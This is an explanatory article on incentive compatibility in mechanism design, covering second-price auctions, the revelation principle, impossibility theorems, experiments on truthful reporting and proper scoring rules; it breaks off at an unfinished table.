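# Incentive compatibility: when honest reporting is the best strategy

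## What does it mean for a rule to make honesty the best strategy?

A rule for making decisions among several parties is incentive compatible when those parties, whether people, firms or machines, do best for themselves by truthfully reporting what only they know. This matters wherever a decision depends on private information. A seller cannot see what a painting is worth to each bidder, and a city council cannot see how much each household would value a new park. Both have to ask, and the people they ask may gain by overstating or understating the value. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term in 1972, and the property became the central constraint of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants. Computer scientists have since applied it to online auctions and, more recently, to the training of AI systems.

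### A sealed-bid sale

A seller with one painting asks each interested buyer for a bid in a closed envelope. The buyers are *agents*, which are participants, human or machine, who hold private information and act to get the best outcome for themselves. An agent's *type* is what it privately knows, which here is the value it puts on the painting. The *mechanism* is the rule that turns the agents' messages into an outcome, including any payments. This sale is a *direct mechanism* because each agent's only message is a report of its type, though nothing forces that report to be true. An auction in which an auctioneer calls out rising prices until one buyer remains is an indirect mechanism, because the buyers never state their values.

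Suppose the seller wants the painting to go to whoever values it most. The highest bidder should then win, and the seller only has to decide what the winner pays. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* starts with two natural choices and shows why they fail. If the winner pays nothing, every buyer gains by bidding an enormous amount. If the winner pays her own bid, honesty leaves her with no profit, because a buyer who values the painting at 70 and bids 70 pays exactly what it is worth to her. If the highest rival bid is 60, she would do better to bid 61 and keep a profit of 9. But she does not know the rival bid, so her best bid depends on a guess about the other buyers, who are also guessing about her.

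The remedy is to charge the winner the second-highest bid. Vickrey proposed this change to sealed bidding in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), and economists call it a second-price or Vickrey auction. The table below shows outcomes for a buyer whose true value is 70. Her profit is 70 minus the price if she wins, and zero if she loses.

| Best rival bid | She bids 55 | She bids 70 (honest) | She bids 85 |
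|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The painting is worth 70 to the bidder. Bidding 55 does no harm when the best rival bid is 50, but when it is 60, she misses the chance to buy the painting for 60 and gain 10. If she bids 85 and the best rival bid is 80, she wins and pays 80, which leaves her 10 worse off than if she had bid 70 and lost. In every row, bidding 70 does at least as well as any other bid.

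Nisan's proof applies the same reasoning to any value and any set of bids. A bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, because the price is set by someone else's bid. She wants to win exactly when that price is below her value, and an honest bid ensures this without any guesswork. Many lies are harmless, as the first and last rows show. The guarantee is only that no lie does better than honesty. Whether real bidders see this and act on it is a separate, empirical question.

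### From the planning debate to Hurwicz

Hurwicz came to the general idea from a much larger question than the sale of a painting, which was whether a socialist state could allocate resources as well as a market does. Economists argued over this in the 1920s and 1930s. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek doubted that planners could collect and process the information they needed about tastes, stocks and methods of production. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered with a hybrid, in which markets would guide production and consumption while the state allocated capital, as Brooks (2026) recounts in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*. Neither side won, which Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, attributes to the limits of the price theory of the day. It could show that free markets are efficient under certain conditions, but this did not prove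 that a command economy must do worse, and the theory offered little for analysing institutions that did not run on prices.

In 1945, Hayek argued that knowledge of wants and resources is scattered among individuals, and that every economic institution has to communicate it somehow. He concluded that economists should compare institutions as ways of communicating this knowledge. His argument left open whether people would communicate it honestly.

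Paul Samuelson pressed that point in 1954 for public goods such as clean air or national security. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl had proposed that people pay for a public good according to how much they say they would pay for a little more of it. Samuelson objected that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). A farmer who would gain greatly from a shared drainage ditch can claim not to care about it, pay little, and still use a ditch that the neighbours mostly paid for. Samuelson also conjectured that any decentralised scheme for public goods would have the same fault.

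Half a century later, Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, agreed with the objection to Lindahl's scheme, because if everyone else tells the truth, the remaining participant will generally gain by lying. He judged that the wider conjecture depends on what counts as decentralised. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard built a scheme in 1977 in which each participant names a number within set limits. The number need not describe anyone's preferences, yet the scheme has equilibria with efficient outcomes, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

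Hurwicz began in 1960 by defining a mechanism as a system of communication in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. Markets and planning offices both fit this definition, so economists could now compare them within one framework. At first, economists mostly studied how much information such systems had to carry and left out incentives. Hurwicz added incentives in a 1972 paper, which Myerson treats as the turning point of the field.

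The idea of incentive compatibility appears as a hint in Hurwicz's 1960 paper, and the term first appears in his 1972 paper. *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) attributes the term to the 1972 paper and cites the page of the 1960 paper that contains the hint. Myerson and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also date the concept to 1972. *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) instead credits the formal definition to a paper it dates to 1962, but it was written much later and partly from personal recollection.

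Ledyard's *Incentive Compatibility* (1989) describes Hurwicz's 1972 notion as covering rule-breaking in general, not only lying. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no participant would profit from breaking its rules. Lying about one's type is the most troublesome breach because nobody can detect it. In a market with very few traders, for example, the rules may require everyone to take prices as given, but a buyer can lower the price by acting as if she wanted less than she does. Nobody else can observe her tastes, so she looks exactly like an honest buyer who wants less. Hurwicz showed in 1972 that even two people exchanging goods can have this incentive to misrepresent their preferences, a result that became the first of the field's impossibility theorems.

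Other kinds of cheating leave traces, but a rule that rewards honest bids does not prevent them. In the second-price auction above, a dishonest seller could slip in a fake bid of 69 and raise the winner's price from 60 to 69. Hurwicz's lecture separates legal strategies, the moves a mechanism provides for, from illegal ones, and calls the game that contains both the "true game". Hurwicz rejected the claim, which economists sometimes make, that an equilibrium is self-enforcing because no player gains by changing strategy alone. That argument covers only switches to other legal strategies, and an illegal one may still leave a player better off. A person or device must make cheating unattractive. One of his examples is a parking-lot exit that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves the wrong way. Most later theory assumes enforcement and deals only with reports.

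### Two strengths of the property

In the second-price auction honesty is safe no matter what the other bidders do. Many useful mechanisms offer less than that, and the difference is easiest to see in symbols. Write *t* for an agent's true type, *r* for any other type it might report, and *s* for the list of reports from everyone else. Let *g*(*t*, *s*) be the outcome that the mechanism selects when the agent reports *t*, and let *u*(*x*, *t*) be the worth of outcome *x* to an agent of type *t*. A direct mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible*, or *strategyproof*, if for every agent

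*u*(*g*(*t*, *s*), *t*) ≥ *u*(*g*(*r*, *s*), *t*)  for every *t*, every *r* and every *s*.

In words, a truthful report is at least as good as any other report, whatever the other participants report. The auction table shows a few cases of this inequality, with *t* equal to 70, *r* equal to 55 or 85, and one row for each of four possible rival bids.

Dasgupta and colleagues argue that a mechanism of this kind requires less information and computation, and that the planner needs to know nothing about the agents' psychology beyond basic self-interest. But they also note that in far too many economic settings, no such mechanism yields a satisfactory outcome.

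The weaker version requires honesty to pay only on average. Let *s* now stand for the others' true types, which they report truthfully, and let *p*(*s* | *t*) be the probability that an agent of type *t* assigns to them. A direct mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if for every agent

Σₛ *p*(*s* | *t*) · *u*(*g*(*t*, *s*), *t*) ≥ Σₛ *p*(*s* | *t*) · *u*(*g*(*r*, *s*), *t*)  for every *t* and every *r*.

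Each side is an expected payoff, which is the sum of the payoffs in every case, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each case is. Under this condition, an agent can regret having been honest once it learns what the others reported. Honesty only has to give it the highest expected payoff beforehand, assuming the others are honest too.

To apply the inequality, we have to specify where its probabilities come from. Economists usually assume a *common prior*, a probability distribution over everyone's types that all agents share and know they share. This approach goes back to John Harsanyi, who worked out in 1967 how to analyse games in which the players know different things. Each agent starts from the shared distribution, learns its own type, and updates its beliefs about the others. If types are independent, an agent learns nothing about the others from its own type. If types are correlated,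 as when a painter comes into fashion and everyone's valuation rises, a bidder with a high value should expect rivals to have high values too. The designer also has to know these beliefs because, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out, the right mechanism will ordinarily change when the beliefs do.

A common prior is a lot to assume. Robert Wilson complained in 1987 that game theorists were treating one player's probability estimates about another as common knowledge, and said the theory would approach reality only as they gave up such assumptions. Brooks, who quotes the complaint, regards the common prior as a loose metaphor for the forces that draw people towards a shared view of the world.

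A strategyproof mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible whatever the prior, because if honesty is at least as good as any lie against every possible *s*, it is also at least as good on any weighted average of them. But a mechanism can be Bayesian incentive compatible for one particular prior without being strategyproof.

### A trade that passes only the weaker test

Myerson gives an example in which a seller owns an object worth either 0 or 80 to him, and a buyer values it at either 20 or 100. Each value has probability one half, and the seller's value is independent of the buyer's. Both traders know all this and care only about expected profit. The seller with value 0 and the buyer with value 100 are eager, meaning they would accept a wide range of prices (Myerson calls them "weak"). The other two types are reluctant. A mediator hears each trader's report in confidence and then recommends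 a price or no trade. Trade is worthwhile unless both traders are reluctant.

Splitting the difference between the reported values fails even the weaker test, because the eager seller can gain by lying. If he is honest, he gets 10 from a reluctant buyer and 50 from an eager one, an average of 30. If he claims that the object is worth 80 to him, he loses the sale to the reluctant buyer but gets 90 from the eager one, an average of 45.

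Myerson repairs it by letting the mediator sometimes call off a trade. Two eager traders still trade for certain at 50. When exactly one of them is eager, they trade with probability *q*, and the eager one makes a margin of *y*. The eager seller then expects ½*qy* + 25 from honesty and ½*q*(100 − *y*) from posing as reluctant. Honesty is at least as good when

*q* ≤ 25 / (50 − *y*).

A larger margin for the eager side therefore permits more trade, but *y* cannot exceed 20, because the reluctant buyer will not pay more than the object is worth to her. When *y* is 20, *q* is 5/6, and the eager seller expects 33.33 whether he lies or not. The same holds for the eager buyer. A reluctant trader who posed as eager would trade at a loss. No trader gains by lying, so the repaired plan is Bayesian incentive compatible.

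It is not strategyproof, as the eager seller's expected profit shows once the two possible buyers are set apart:

| Buyer's report | Seller honest (reports 0) | Seller lies (reports 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant (20) | 16.67 | 0 |
| Eager (100) | 50 | 66.67 |
| Average at even odds | 33.33 | 33.33 |

If the seller learns that the buyer is eager before making his own report, he earns 66.67 by lying and 50 by being honest, so the traders must report to the mediator separately. Lying can also be more profitable when the seller is only more confident that the buyer is eager. If he believes the probability is 0.6 instead of 0.5, he expects to earn 40 by lying and 36.67 by being honest. Lying is better at any probability above 0.5 because Myerson designed the plan for a prior of 0.5, where the two have the same expected payoff.

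Inducing honesty also means losing some worthwhile trades. Exactly one trader is eager half of the time, and the mediator calls off a worthwhile trade in a sixth of those cases, so the chance of losing one is 1/12. No symmetric plan that meets the constraints produces trade more often, and the same limit applies to other ways of haggling because of the revelation principle, which ties the equilibria of any mechanism to those of direct ones. A mediator who wanted the seller to be honest no matter what he had learned about the buyer could cut *q* to 5/8. The seller would then earn 5/8 × 80, or 50, by lying to an eager buyer, the same as by telling the truth. The plan would be strategyproof, but worthwhile trades would fail with probability 3/16, more than twice as often.

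## How far can rules make people honest, and do people respond?

The limit on trade in Myerson's example holds for every way of haggling because of the *revelation principle*: for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and produces the same outcomes.

### Why an honest version always exists

Suppose people are in an equilibrium of some complicated mechanism, where each person's strategy specifies the message to send for every type she might have. Now suppose a clerk asks each person for her type and submits the message that this type sends in the equilibrium. If she reports honestly, the clerk sends the message she would have chosen herself. She has no reason to lie, because a false report would only send another type's message, which she could have sent without the clerk and had no reason to.

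In symbols, let *h*(*m*, *k*) be the outcome of the original mechanism when an agent sends message *m* and the others send the list of messages *k*. In equilibrium, an agent of type *t* sends σ(*t*), and others with types *s* send τ(*s*). The clerk's direct mechanism is

*g*(*t*, *s*) = *h*(σ(*t*), τ(*s*)).

Since σ(*t*) is the agent's best message in the equilibrium,

Σₛ *p*(*s* | *t*) · *u*(*h*(σ(*t*), τ(*s*)), *t*) ≥ Σₛ *p*(*s* | *t*) · *u*(*h*(*m*, τ(*s*)), *t*)  for every message *m*.

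One of those messages is σ(*r*), the message of another type *r*. Putting σ(*r*) in place of *m* and writing *g* for *h* gives

Σₛ *p*(*s* | *t*) · *u*(*g*(*t*, *s*), *t*) ≥ Σₛ *p*(*s* | *t*) · *u*(*g*(*r*, *s*), *t*),

which is the definition of Bayesian incentive compatibility. If the original strategies were dominant, the inequality holds for each *s* separately and the direct mechanism is strategyproof. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium later in the decade.

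A first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, is a good test case. Two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If the rival bids half her value, a bid of *b*, up to 50, wins whenever the rival's value is below 2*b*. A bidder with value *v* therefore expects a profit of (*v* − *b*) × 2*b*/100, which is largest when *b* = *v*/2. Bidding half one's value is thus the best reply to a rival who does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid this way.

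In the direct version, the clerk bids half of each reported value, so the higher report wins and the winner pays half of what she reported. A bidder with a value of 70 who reports honestly has a 0.7 chance of gaining 35, for an expected gain of 24.5. Reporting either 60 or 80 would reduce the expected gain to 24 (0.6 × 40 or 0.8 × 30). Honesty is her best strategy only in the Bayesian sense, because if she knew that the rival had reported 40, she would report 41 and pay 20.50. The clerk also has to know the distribution of values and the number of bidders. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of the value, so bidders would have a reason to lie if the clerk still bid half.

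### What the principle leaves open

The revelation principle mainly narrows the search for the best mechanism, without enlarging the set of achievable goals. A designer need only consider honest direct mechanisms, because if none of them achieves a goal, no other mechanism will.

Incentive compatibility also does not rule out other, worse equilibria, even in the second-price auction. Suppose a buyer who values a painting at 20 bids 1,000, and a buyer who values it at 70 bids nothing. The first gets the painting for free, although the second values it more. The second could win only by bidding more than 1,000 and paying 1,000, so neither gains by changing her bid alone. This equilibrium requires a reckless bid, but others are more plausible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes auctions of divisible goods in which each bidder bids aggressively for her expected share and very little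 for anything beyond it, so the bidders divide the goods at a very low price. It cites the British electricity market as an example of such tacit collusion.

Eric Maskin worked out in 1977 when a designer can make every equilibrium a good one, assuming that the participants know each other's preferences. The goal has to be monotonic, meaning that if it selects an outcome, it must still do so after any change in preferences that does not lower that outcome against any alternative in anyone's ranking. With at least three participants, monotonicity is enough if the goal also selects any outcome that all but one of them rank first.

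The clerk must also be trustworthy. In a second-price auction, for example, a dishonest seller can slip in a fake bid to raise the price. Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, study an auctioneer who may break the rules in any way that no single bidder would detect. They consider revenue-maximising auctions in which only the winner pays and the bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution. Among these, the first-price auction is the only sealed-bid format that gives the auctioneer no incentive to cheat, since the winner can check the price against her own bid. The ascending auction is the only strategyproof format that does so.

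### Three impossibility theorems

Hurwicz's 1972 theorem shows that no mechanism for trading private goods in a standard exchange economy can meet three requirements at once: truth is a dominant strategy, nobody ends up worse off than by staying out, and the result is always efficient. *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* (Ledyard, 1978) states the result more cautiously, saying that there is at least one economy in which every efficient mechanism with a no-trade option gives someone a reason to distort information.

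The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from 1973 and 1975, covers collective choices without payments, such as elections. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule is dictatorship, under which one fixed person always gets her favourite. Plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, is therefore not strategyproof. Suppose four of nine voters favour A, three favour B, and two favour C with B as their second choice. If all vote honestly, A wins. If the two supporters of C vote for B instead, B wins with five votes, which they prefer to a win for A.

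Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism produces trade between two people exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, if both take part voluntarily and no outsider adds money. This holds even when honesty has to be the best strategy only on average. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and that the ranges overlap, so neither side knows in advance whether trade is worthwhile.

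The Academy gives the size of the loss when both values are uniform between 0 and 1, each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the best equilibrium, sellers generally ask for more than their value and buyers offer less, so they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This excludes 7/16 of worthwhile trades, but those are the least valuable ones, so the traders still realise 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains, which is the most any mechanism can achieve. The same auction has infinitely many other equilibria, and in the worst of them nobody trades.

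With private goods, the losses shrink as more buyers and sellers join the market. But if a public project needs the consent of every member of a group, the probability of funding it can fall to zero as the group grows, even when everyone knows that all could gain. French villages required unanimity to drain marshes or enclose fields, while English villages did not. The Academy suggests this may partly explain why productivity grew faster in English farming than in French farming between 1600 and 1800.

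### Ways around the theorems, and what they cost

Designers can sometimes avoid the assumptions behind each theorem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order, but many choices lie along a line, such as a tax rate or the temperature of a shared office. Preferences are *single-peaked* if each person has an ideal point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Choosing the median of the reported ideals is then strategyproof. With ideals of 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the office is set to 20. If the person who wants 23 reported 30, the median would still be 20, and any report below 20 would make the room colder. Similarly, the person who wants 18 cannot make the room colder by misreporting, and any report above 20 would make it warmer. The rule fails for options that do not fit on one line, and it does not account for how strongly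 people feel.

Payments offer a wider escape. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 extended the idea behind Vickrey's auction to public goods, and economists call the whole family *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* mechanisms. In the simplest version, a group builds a project if the reported values add up to more than its cost, and each person then pays the cost minus everyone else's reported values. Take a bridge that costs 90 and is worth 50, 30 and 20 to three people:

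| Person | Value | Others' reports | Fee (90 − others' reports) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Second | 30 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Third | 20 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 70 | 30 |

As in the second-price auction, the second person's report affects whether the bridge is built but not her fee of 20. If she reported 15, the bridge would not be built and she would lose a gain of 10. If the bridge were worth 15 to her and she reported 25, it would be built and she would be 5 worse off. Honesty is dominant for the other two for the same reason. If the three had instead split the cost in proportion to their reports, the first person would have paid 45 when honest and about 40.50 after reporting 41.

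But the fees raise 70, and the bridge costs 90. The fees fall short because they encourage honesty by giving each of the three people the bridge's entire net benefit of 10, for a total of 30. Someone outside the group has to supply the missing 20. Other versions add charges that depend only on the other people's reports. These can leave a surplus instead, and returning it to the participants removes their reason to be honest. The method also assumes that a person's value for the project does not depend on her wealth.

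In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a scheme that balances its budget by meeting a weaker standard, Bayesian incentive compatibility. Each participant receives a reward, paid by the others, equal to the average benefit her report brings them, given the common prior. What she pays towards their rewards does not depend on her own report, so honesty gives her the highest expected payoff. Money only moves between participants, so the payments always sum to zero.

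Under this scheme, every worthwhile trade goes ahead, but only if somebody can compel the traders to join. Suppose again that the seller values an object at 0 or 80 and the buyer values it at 20 or 100. A seller who reports 0 always sells, which is worth 60 to the buyer on average. A seller who reports 80 sells only to a buyer who values the object at 100, which is worth 50 on average. The buyer therefore pays the seller 55 on average. A buyer who values the object at 20 gets it half of the time, a benefit of 10, so she expects to lose 45. The seller could pay her a fixed sum of 45 to take part, but a seller who values the object at 80 expects to gain only 30 from the scheme and would refuse.

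### What people do when honesty is optimal

These results assume that participants find their best strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that strategyproofness does not imply that people recognise, trust or follow the honest strategy.

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, tested this with business and economics students at the University of Houston. Each student received a random value between $0 and $28.30, bid against four or nine others, and kept any profit. After every round the students saw all the bids and values. The researchers compared auctions in which the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Theory predicts bids below value in the first, equal to value in the second and above value in the third. With five bidders, the bids were as follows, counting anything within five cents of the value as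 equal:

| Winner pays | Below value | Equal to value | Above value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bid | 92.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Second-highest bid | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| Third-highest bid | 4.2% | 6.1% | 89.8% |

The students responded to the pricing rule, but in the one auction where honesty was optimal, two thirds of bids were too high. Kagel and Levin suggest that bidders think bidding higher improves their chance of winning at little extra cost, and that they seldom learn otherwise from experience. An overbidder loses money only when the second-highest bid falls between her value and her bid. Winners lost money about a quarter of the time, and only 2 of 21 students finished with five or more consecutive rounds of exactly honest bids.

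Higher stakes and professional advice do not remove such mistakes. American medical students rank the hospitals where they want to train, and an algorithm assigns them. Each hospital provisionally holds its best applicants, and a student whom it rejects moves on to the next hospital on her list. Listing a long shot first does not hurt her chances elsewhere, so students do best by ranking honestly. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, recruited 1,714 students from 25 medical schools just after they had submitted their real lists. The students ranked five imaginary programmes, each worth a stated gift-card payment of up to $50, and were told that the usual algorithm would assign the places. Each student had a chance at every programme, so only a list in order of payment maximised expected earnings, but 23%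 submitted a different list. Misreporting varied with students' reasoning ability and overconfidence, and with the test score the researchers had randomly assigned them.

Errors in this exercise may differ from errors in the real match, where nobody can observe true preferences. For *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Rees-Jones surveyed graduates of 23 medical schools about their real lists. 17% said their lists were not truthful, and 5% gave strategic reasons. The others who said this may have had different motives or understood the question differently. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy Proof Environment* compares what applicants say with submitted rankings that are plainly false, and finds that surveys understate misreporting.

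One remedy is to tell people that honest reporting is their best strategy, but they may have reason to doubt it. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Google wrongly claimed that bidding one's true value was a dominant strategy in its early advertising auctions.

Explaining the incentives in detail can even backfire, as Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found for reports of beliefs. They told students the chance that a computer would select a red urn over a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and asked them to state that chance. The report set the student's odds of winning $8 under a payment rule, the binarized scoring rule, that gives the best overall odds for a truthful answer. All the students heard that accuracy maximised their chances. About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment, which differed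 in how much else they learned:

| Information about the payment rule | False reports, all cases | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact odds for each possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Exact odds and a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw the figures tended to shift their answers towards 50%. Someone who knows that the chance of red is 80% and says so has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Saying 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%, which may seem a small loss compared with the better odds if the urn is blue. In another version, students learned the odds gradually from feedback, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. When the researchers removed the question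 about beliefs and offered only the pairs of odds, most students still did not choose the best pair.

Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women when the researchers withheld the figures, as in the original, but the gap disappeared when participants saw the figures. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the centre, but only by reanalysing the original data.

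Incentives may still be useful. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which truthful payment rules outperformed other payment rules, which in turn outperformed no payment. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon have since compared such rules with unpaid questions online. Their results suggest that the rules' theoretical advantage does not always produce better data.

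### Making the honest strategy obvious

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) argues that some strategyproof mechanisms are hard to understand because people must reason separately about each thing the others might do. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at the first point where any other strategy departs from it, the worst possible outcome of keeping to it is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if every participant has such a strategy.

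The sealed second-price auction fails this test because the best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty. A bidder who values an object at $10 might bid $11 and win it for $8, or bid $10 and win nothing. To see that honesty is still her best strategy, she has to notice that these two results come from different sets of rival bids. An ascending auction, in which a clock raises the price until one bidder remains, passes the test. While the price is below $10, quitting gets her nothing, and she can do no worse by staying in and planning to quit at $10. Above $10, staying can only bring her a loss or nothing.

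Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four, without advising them how to play. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $8.04 under sealed bids and $3.19 with the clock. In the next five rounds, the average differences were $4.99 and $1.77. Li also had students divide four cash prizes in a random order of priority. When they submitted ranked lists in advance, 36% of games ended differently from how honest play would have ended. When they took turns picking from the remaining prizes, 7% of games did. The gap was almost the same, at 40% against 8%, in a single round with new participants and prizes twelve times as large.

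Rees-Jones and Skowronek note that no obviously strategyproof mechanism exists for stable matching, in which no student and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Using an obviously strategyproof mechanism to match medical students would therefore mean giving up stability.

It is also unclear why the clock works, because it not only makes honesty obvious in Li's sense but also lets bidders watch the price rise and see rivals drop out. Experimenters in Berlin reran Li's auctions with added formats that separated these features, including one in which bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock carry them out. Live bidding reduced errors in the first round. After about three rounds, however, watching the clock accounted for roughly half of the improvement and seeing rivals leave for almost 40%. Live bidding, the only feature that makes honesty obvious by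 Li's definition, contributed about 12%, which was not statistically significant. A seller who needs sealed bids might therefore get much of the benefit by letting bidders watch a clock carry out their bids.

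## How can a belief be rewarded for honesty?

In auctions and votes, people report what they want, but a weather service or an investor asks them what they think will happen. An agent's type is then her belief about an event. This belief is as private as a bidder's value, but the payment can depend on the truth because people eventually learn whether the event happened. If nobody will ever learn the truth, as with many restaurant reviews, the payment has to depend on other people's reports, and the guarantee of honesty is weaker.

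### Paying for a forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7, and her employer pays her the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she reports *r*, she receives *r* dollars if it rains and 1 − *r* dollars if it stays dry. She expects

0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) = 0.3 + 0.4*r*,

which grows with *r*, so she should claim to be certain. An honest report earns 58 cents on average, and a report of 1 earns 70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that this payment also fails for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature.

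The Brier score, which dates from 1950, instead charges the forecaster the square of her error. She loses (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it does not. If her belief is *p*, her expected loss is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Her report affects only the term (*r* − *p*)², which is the extra loss she expects from lying and is zero only when *r* equals *p*. If her belief is 0.7, she expects to lose 0.21 if she reports it honestly, 0.22 if she reports 0.8 and 0.30 if she reports 1.

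A payment rule is a *strictly proper scoring rule* if a forecaster maximizes her expected payment only by reporting her true belief. It is *proper* if honest reporting does at least as well as any other report. For example, a rule that pays her a dollar when the outcome she rated more likely occurs is proper but not strictly proper. If she believes an event has a probability of 0.7, any report above 0.5 gives her the same expected payment.

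The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Her expected score is *p* log *r* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *r*), and its slope, *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), is zero only at *r* = *p*. Unlike the Brier loss, the logarithmic loss has no upper limit as a mistaken forecast becomes more confident. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier loss is 0.98 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.001, the Brier loss is hardly larger, at 0.998, but the logarithmic loss is 6.9.

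Both rules come from one recipe, which produces every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event, apart from some technical exceptions. Take any strictly convex function *G*, meaning one whose graph curves upwards, so that each tangent touches it once and otherwise lies below it. Pay *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*) if the event happens and *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*) if it does not. A forecaster with belief *p* then expects

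*G*(*r*) + (*p* − *r*)*G*′(*r*).

Her expected payment is the height, at *p*, of the tangent drawn at *r*. Every other tangent passes below the curve at *p*, so she does best by reporting *p*, her actual belief. Conversely, every proper rule comes from a convex curve. The expected payment from a fixed report is a straight line in *p*. Honest reporting always earns the highest payment on any of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex. The Brier score comes from *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), and the logarithmic score from *G*(*p*) = *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

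John McCarthy found the general form in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made Savage's version rigorous and, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts, completed the characterisation for general outcomes. The same geometry applies to the second-price auction. An honest bidder's profit is zero until her value reaches the highest rival bid, then rises one for one with her value, so her profit curve is also convex.

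Small adjustments can make a proper scoring rule improper. Meteorologists often report a "skill score", which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have achieved. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. With the Brier score, though, the gain from misreporting one's beliefs fades as the number of forecasts grows.

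The case for honesty also assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected payment, has no stake in what others do with the forecast, and cannot influence the event. If she is risk-averse, she will hedge by reporting a probability closer to 0.5. For example, if she is paid 1 minus her Brier loss, values money by its square root, and believes the event has a probability of 0.7, her best report is about 0.65. Paying her in lottery tickets removes this motive, because anyone who prefers winning to losing wants the highest chance of the prize. The binarized scoring rule pays this way, but the students Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied often misreported under it.

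### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park but rent a banquet hall instead if the forecast chance of rain exceeds some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. When his belief is just below the threshold, exaggerating slightly barely lowers his expected score and gets him the kickback.

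Boutilier proposes a payment that becomes a proper score once the forecaster's gain from the decision is added. In effect, the mayor deducts the kickback, so she has to know how large it is. If she knows it only roughly, the payment can limit how far the forecaster will misreport and how much this worsens her decision, but it cannot in general ensure honesty.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, ask what a decision-maker can do if she cannot change the payment and can only choose how to respond to the forecast. Suppose an agent reports the probability that its project will succeed, pays the Brier loss, and values approval at 0.09 on the same scale. The decision-maker wants to approve only projects whose chance of success is at least 0.6. Since a lie costs (*r* − *p*)², the agent will stretch its report by up to √0.09, or 0.3, to win approval. A bar at 0.6 therefore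 admits every belief from 0.3 upwards, whereas a bar at 0.9 admits exactly the right ones:

| True belief | Report with a bar at 0.6 | Report with a bar at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
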